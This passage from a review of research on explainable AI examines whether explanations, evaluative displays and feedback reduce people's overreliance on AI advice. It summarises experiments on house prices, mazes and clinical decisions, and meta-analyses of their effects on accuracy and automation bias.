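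Better skills could still reduce overreliance later, because someone who knows more about exercise is more likely to spot bad advice. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test this, because they measured learning only at the end of the session and without AI advice.

### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a larger change. Miller argues that even with cognitive forcing, the system explains only its own choice, when people making a decision need to compare several possibilities. In what Miller calls evaluative AI, the user considers an option and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The system does not have to recommend anything.

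A clinician inclined to approve the chemotherapy prescription would see that good tolerance of earlier treatment supports approval and that the platelet count of 60 weighs against it. She could then look at the evidence for and against rejecting the prescription. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be better in some settings, such as when an organisation has to make decisions on a large scale.

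Le and colleagues tested the proposal with 302 online participants, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The system measured how strongly each feature of a house supported each price range with a quantity called the weight of evidence:

$$W=\log\frac{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{this price range})}{P(\text{feature}\mid\text{the other two ranges})}$$

$W$ is the weight that a feature, such as the age of the house, gives to a price range. The top of the fraction is how common the feature is among houses in that range, and the bottom is how common it is among the rest. In an invented example, if 60% of low-priced houses are old but only 15% of the others are, being old has a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of a low price. A negative weight is evidence against that price range.

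One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence, but not which of the three price ranges it supported. The third saw the evidence on all three ranges but no prediction. Everyone judged 12 houses, and the AI was right about six.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong predictions | 74% | 54% | 53% |
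| Agreed with correct predictions | 82% | 59% | 76% |

Showing people evidence on every option reduced their agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 points and with correct ones by about 7. The gap between the two rates grew from 8 points to 22, so this design, unlike most of those so far, seems to have helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones. People also gave better probability estimates, with an average Brier score of 0.267 compared with 0.290. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better.

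Hiding the prediction without showing the evidence on other options worked much worse. People who did not know what the evidence supported often ignored it and relied on their own knowledge of houses, so they also lost the benefit of correct predictions.

The advantage depends on how accurate the AI is. If it is right in a share $p$ of cases, showing evidence on every option reduces agreement with correct predictions by about $6.6p$ percentage points across all cases, and agreement with wrong ones by about $20.6(1-p)$ points. These reductions are equal when $p$ is about 76%. Above that accuracy, people would make fewer right decisions overall with this design, even if they replaced every wrong prediction they avoided with the right answer. With three price ranges, they would sometimes choose another wrong answer instead, so the true break-even point is lower. The high share of wrong predictions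 therefore favoured this design, as it did the counterfactuals for stroke exercises.

Some of the 53% must be people who would have made the same mistake as the AI on their own, but the experiment can't show how many because nobody estimated prices without help.

The AI still influences users when its recommendation is hidden, because the model also chooses by adding up the weights. Le and colleagues note that if all the options start out equally likely, the model predicts the one with the highest total. A user who weighs the evidence as the model does will therefore reach the hidden prediction, even when it is wrong.

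This happened in a follow-up experiment, in which 95 other people explained their choices. All the evidence on one house favoured a medium price, but the correct answer was high. Everyone who saw the evidence on every option chose medium. The display worked better when the evidence was mixed. People noticed that two price ranges had similar support and used their own judgment, for instance by giving more weight to the location than to the fireplaces.

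Showing the clinician evidence on every option would not expose last week's platelet count either, but any evidence in favour of approval might make them hesitate and check.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. It describes the approach as best suited to experts making important decisions with time to explore the options. All three groups in Le and colleagues' experiment took about 18 minutes, so the extra evidence did not slow people down. But they had only six features and three price ranges to consider, while a doctor choosing among 20 diagnoses could face hundreds of pieces of evidence.

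Developers have begun to build such tools for medicine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents one that shows the evidence for and against several diagnoses of a skin lesion. The experiment on house prices used laypeople. Doctors may use the evidence differently, since they can recognise when the model relies on a medically irrelevant feature.

### Will people keep thinking?

de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that researchers have mostly tested cognitive forcing and similar methods in single, short sessions. The effects could fade as people get used to the interface. A pharmacist who has to enter her own answer before every recommendation may soon enter whatever comes to mind, and one who has to wait 30 seconds may use the time to answer an email. Naiseh and colleagues saw clinicians begin to overlook explanations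 within ten cases, so a trial of these interfaces would need to follow the same people for weeks and keep measuring how much wrong and correct advice they accept.

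## What reviews and pooled results show

Most experiments so far included too few cases of wrong advice to show whether explanations make people accept wrong advice more often. Combining studies should give a more precise answer, provided they measured the same thing.

### A review of research on automation bias

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. It concludes that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias.

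Romeo and Conti's review contains less evidence on explanations than its totals suggest. Only about a dozen of the studies tested explanations, and 9,000 of the participants came from one study by Horowitz and Kahn, in which people identified aeroplanes with the help of AI recommendations. Romeo and Conti did not calculate an average effect, so their conclusion depends on how they read the individual studies. For example, they write that offering several types of explanation is "proven" not to help people recognise wrong advice, but the experiment they cite, Naiseh's with clinicians, had only 41 wrong recommendations per condition and could have missed a sizeable benefit.

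The selection rules also excluded much of the field. Romeo and Conti accepted only peer-reviewed journal articles in English from 2015 to April 2025, not conference papers or preprints. Computer scientists publish many of their main results at conferences, so the review leaves out work such as Bansal and colleagues' experiment with 1,626 people. Romeo and Conti acknowledge that their search terms also missed several relevant studies.

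Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can fail by being too complicated or too simple. In one experiment they cite, by Cecil and colleagues with 1,403 people, complex explanations of hiring advice were hard to process and did not offset the harm from wrong advice. In another, by Jacobs and colleagues with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, the simplest explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong. Romeo and Conti recommend a balance between simplicity and detail, but these studies don't show where that balance lies. The maze experiments suggest that it is more useful to ask whether an explanation makes checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the problem alone.

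They also conclude that greater AI literacy reduces automation bias. The main evidence is again from Horowitz and Kahn, who found that people with little knowledge of AI tended to distrust it, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge relied on it most appropriately. This finding doesn't fit well with Romeo and Conti's warning that explanations are especially likely to mislead people with low AI literacy. If the pattern is right, a short training course could make some beginners more prone to automation bias by moving them from distrust to overconfidence.

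### How much explanations add to accuracy

A meta-analysis averages results from different experiments after converting them to a common scale. The ones below use Hedges' $g$, which is roughly

$$g=\frac{\text{average score in one group}-\text{average score in the other}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

If people's accuracy in an experiment has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a $g$ of 0.1 means a difference of one point.

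*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combines experiments from nine articles, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines experiments from 27. Both include only classification tasks and compare AI help with explanations to AI help without them and to no AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) addresses a broader question, using 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people who had AI help to people alone and to whichever of the person and the AI did better alone.

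| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag | AI with explanations against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Schemmer and colleagues | AI with explanations against no AI | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Haag | AI with explanations against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
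| Vaccaro and colleagues | Person with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the AI's advice, and explanations add very little. Even the small gain that Haag found may be an overestimate. The gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those that reported results selectively, but only 0.05 in studies with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

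The effect also varies widely around the average. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect of adding explanations in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so explanations could substantially help or harm depending on the setting.

Small differences in how reviews define an explanation can change which experiments enter the average. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, so they classed all the AI-assisted groups in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as having explanations. This apparently excluded one of the largest experiments from their comparison of AI assistance with and without explanations. Haag instead classed a prediction with a confidence score as AI assistance without an explanation.

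Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and they suggest that researchers put less emphasis on explanations. Who was better at the task mattered more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (effect size 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

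### Comparing kinds of explanation

Haag also made separate estimates for three kinds of explanation, each compared with AI alone.

| Kind | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance. The differences were not significant (p = 0.49), but the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough that either could be clearly better or clearly worse than feature attribution.

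Haag's categories don't match the usual distinctions either. The feature-attribution group includes both local and global explanations, so it can't show which works better. The counterfactual group includes Anchors, the if-then rules that Cau and Spano tested, which describe what would keep an output the same rather than what would change it. Written explanations have no category of their own.

Experiments that directly compare two formats avoid some of these problems. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, written reasoning significantly increased overreliance, while highlighting parts of the text did not. But there are too few of these comparisons, and their tasks differ too much, to rank the formats reliably.

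### Does feedback make explanations useful?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that earlier experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on whether each decision was right.

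People and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31) when people had explanations but no feedback. With both explanations and feedback, the combination did better (0.30), although the interval, −0.18 to 0.48, included zero. Both numbers compare the combination with the better of the person and the AI, not with advice that came without explanations, so they don't measure the effect of adding explanations.

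The idea is plausible, since people who see which outputs were wrong can learn what the explanations for those outputs had in common. But only 24 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so the tasks may explain the difference. Feedback is also not enough by itself. Marusich and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had been right, and written explanations still did not improve their accuracy. Many professionals get feedback late or never. A clinician who wrongly rejects a prescription may not find out what would have happened if she had approved it.

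### Good on one measure, bad on another

Accuracy is the main outcome in these meta-analyses, and none of them pooled how often people accept wrong advice with and without explanations. A higher average accuracy can therefore hide an increase in automation bias, as it does in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. In that experiment, the AI was right 75% of the time, and people used interfaces that showed different amounts of detail about its advice.

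| | Simplest interface | Richest interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Right decisions (calculated) | 61.8% | 66.9% |

If we count every rejection of wrong advice as a right decision, accuracy rose by about 5 points, which would count as a success for the richer interface in a meta-analysis of accuracy. But people also accepted wrong advice 8 points more often. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong advice grew only from about 12 points to 13, so they became hardly any better at telling the two apart.

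Researchers also define overreliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. The studies split ten, ten and two among three competing views of what it means. Seven reported that an intervention, such as an explanation, improved appropriate reliance, five reported that it made reliance less appropriate, and six reported no explicit effect. Some of this disagreement may come from how the studies measured reliance.

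*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter. It combines ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI wrongly contradicted people, they kept their correct answer 80% of the time, so overreliance was fairly rare by that measure. When the AI contradicted them and was right, they switched only 34% of the time, so underreliance looks like the bigger problem.

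These figures leave out the cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, and people disagreed with it in 13%, so they must have shared its mistake in about 10%. If they kept those answers and also switched to the AI's wrong answer in a fifth of the disagreements, they ended up with its answer in

$$\frac{10+0.2\times 13}{23}\approx 55\%$$

of the cases it got wrong. The same people can therefore appear to resist 80% of wrong advice or to accept more than half of it. The first measure is better for isolating the AI's influence, and the second for estimating how many of its mistakes will get through.

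Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure that prevents automation bias by hiding the AI's answer from people. A person and the AI decide separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. This was about 4 points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, and it was more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. But when the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than giving advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. If cases are hard for people too, they will miss many of the AI's mistakes even when it hasn't influenced them.

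### Should researchers give up on explanations?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the field rests on several false assumptions, including that explanations can calibrate users' trust. They criticize explanations added after the fact to complex models to help users decide when to trust those models. They don't object to models simple enough to understand directly, or to developers using explanation tools to find faults.

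Afroogh and colleagues' evidence on trust calibration is selective. The main experiment they quote appears to be Buçinca and colleagues' study of meals, which can't show that explanations increased overreliance because nobody received the same AI advice without them. They also cite a study of 457 clinicians, whose diagnoses became 9.1 points less accurate when a biased AI gave them advice with explanations. Biased advice would probably have lowered accuracy without explanations too, so the study shows that explanations didn't prevent the drop, but not that they contributed to it.

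In the pooled results, adding explanations raised accuracy by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The gain should be much larger if explanations usually helped people tell right advice from wrong, so developers can't assume that an explanation will calibrate trust. But results varied widely between studies, and highlighted paths greatly reduced overreliance in the maze experiments. Both findings count against the stronger claim that explanations can't calibrate trust at all.

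Afroogh and colleagues propose largely replacing these explanations with verification, in which experts test a system and certify how well it performs. They compare this to paracetamol, which doctors prescribed for decades because trials showed that it worked, although nobody fully understood how. Certification could help people decide how much to trust a system in general, but a clinician could not use it to judge whether a particular recommendation is wrong, and it might make her less inclined to check. Afroogh and colleagues also recommend making users actively question the AI's advice, which is closer to cognitive forcing and addresses individual cases more directly.

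### What pooling cannot settle

The effect of an explanation on accuracy depends on how often the experimenters made the AI wrong. Suppose that, in a task with two possible answers, an explanation raises people's acceptance of right and wrong advice alike by 10 percentage points. Accuracy rises by 6 points if the AI is right 80% of the time, stays the same if it is right half the time, and falls by 2 points if it is right 40% of the time. In a meta-analysis, these would count as three different effects, although people responded to the explanation in the same way. Many experimenters use unusually high error rates to get enough wrong advice to study, so the accuracy effects they measure are a poor guide to what would happen with a better system.

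Averaging across tasks has a similar weakness. A highlighted path through a maze and a list of features behind a loan decision are both local explanations, but the path makes the AI's answer much easier to check. A single average for local explanations therefore depends heavily on how many experiments used each kind of task.

The participants, procedures and length of the studies also limit the evidence, and larger samples of the same kind won't fix this. Raees and Papangelis classed the participants as novices in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Twenty studies also used a procedure with several steps, usually asking participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice, which may itself reduce overreliance. Studies that last a single session can't show whether an effect persists.

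Researchers could settle some of these questions with data they already have if they published every decision and whether the AI's advice was right. Others could then pool acceptance rates separately for correct and wrong advice, and estimate how each type of explanation would perform with an AI of any given accuracy.
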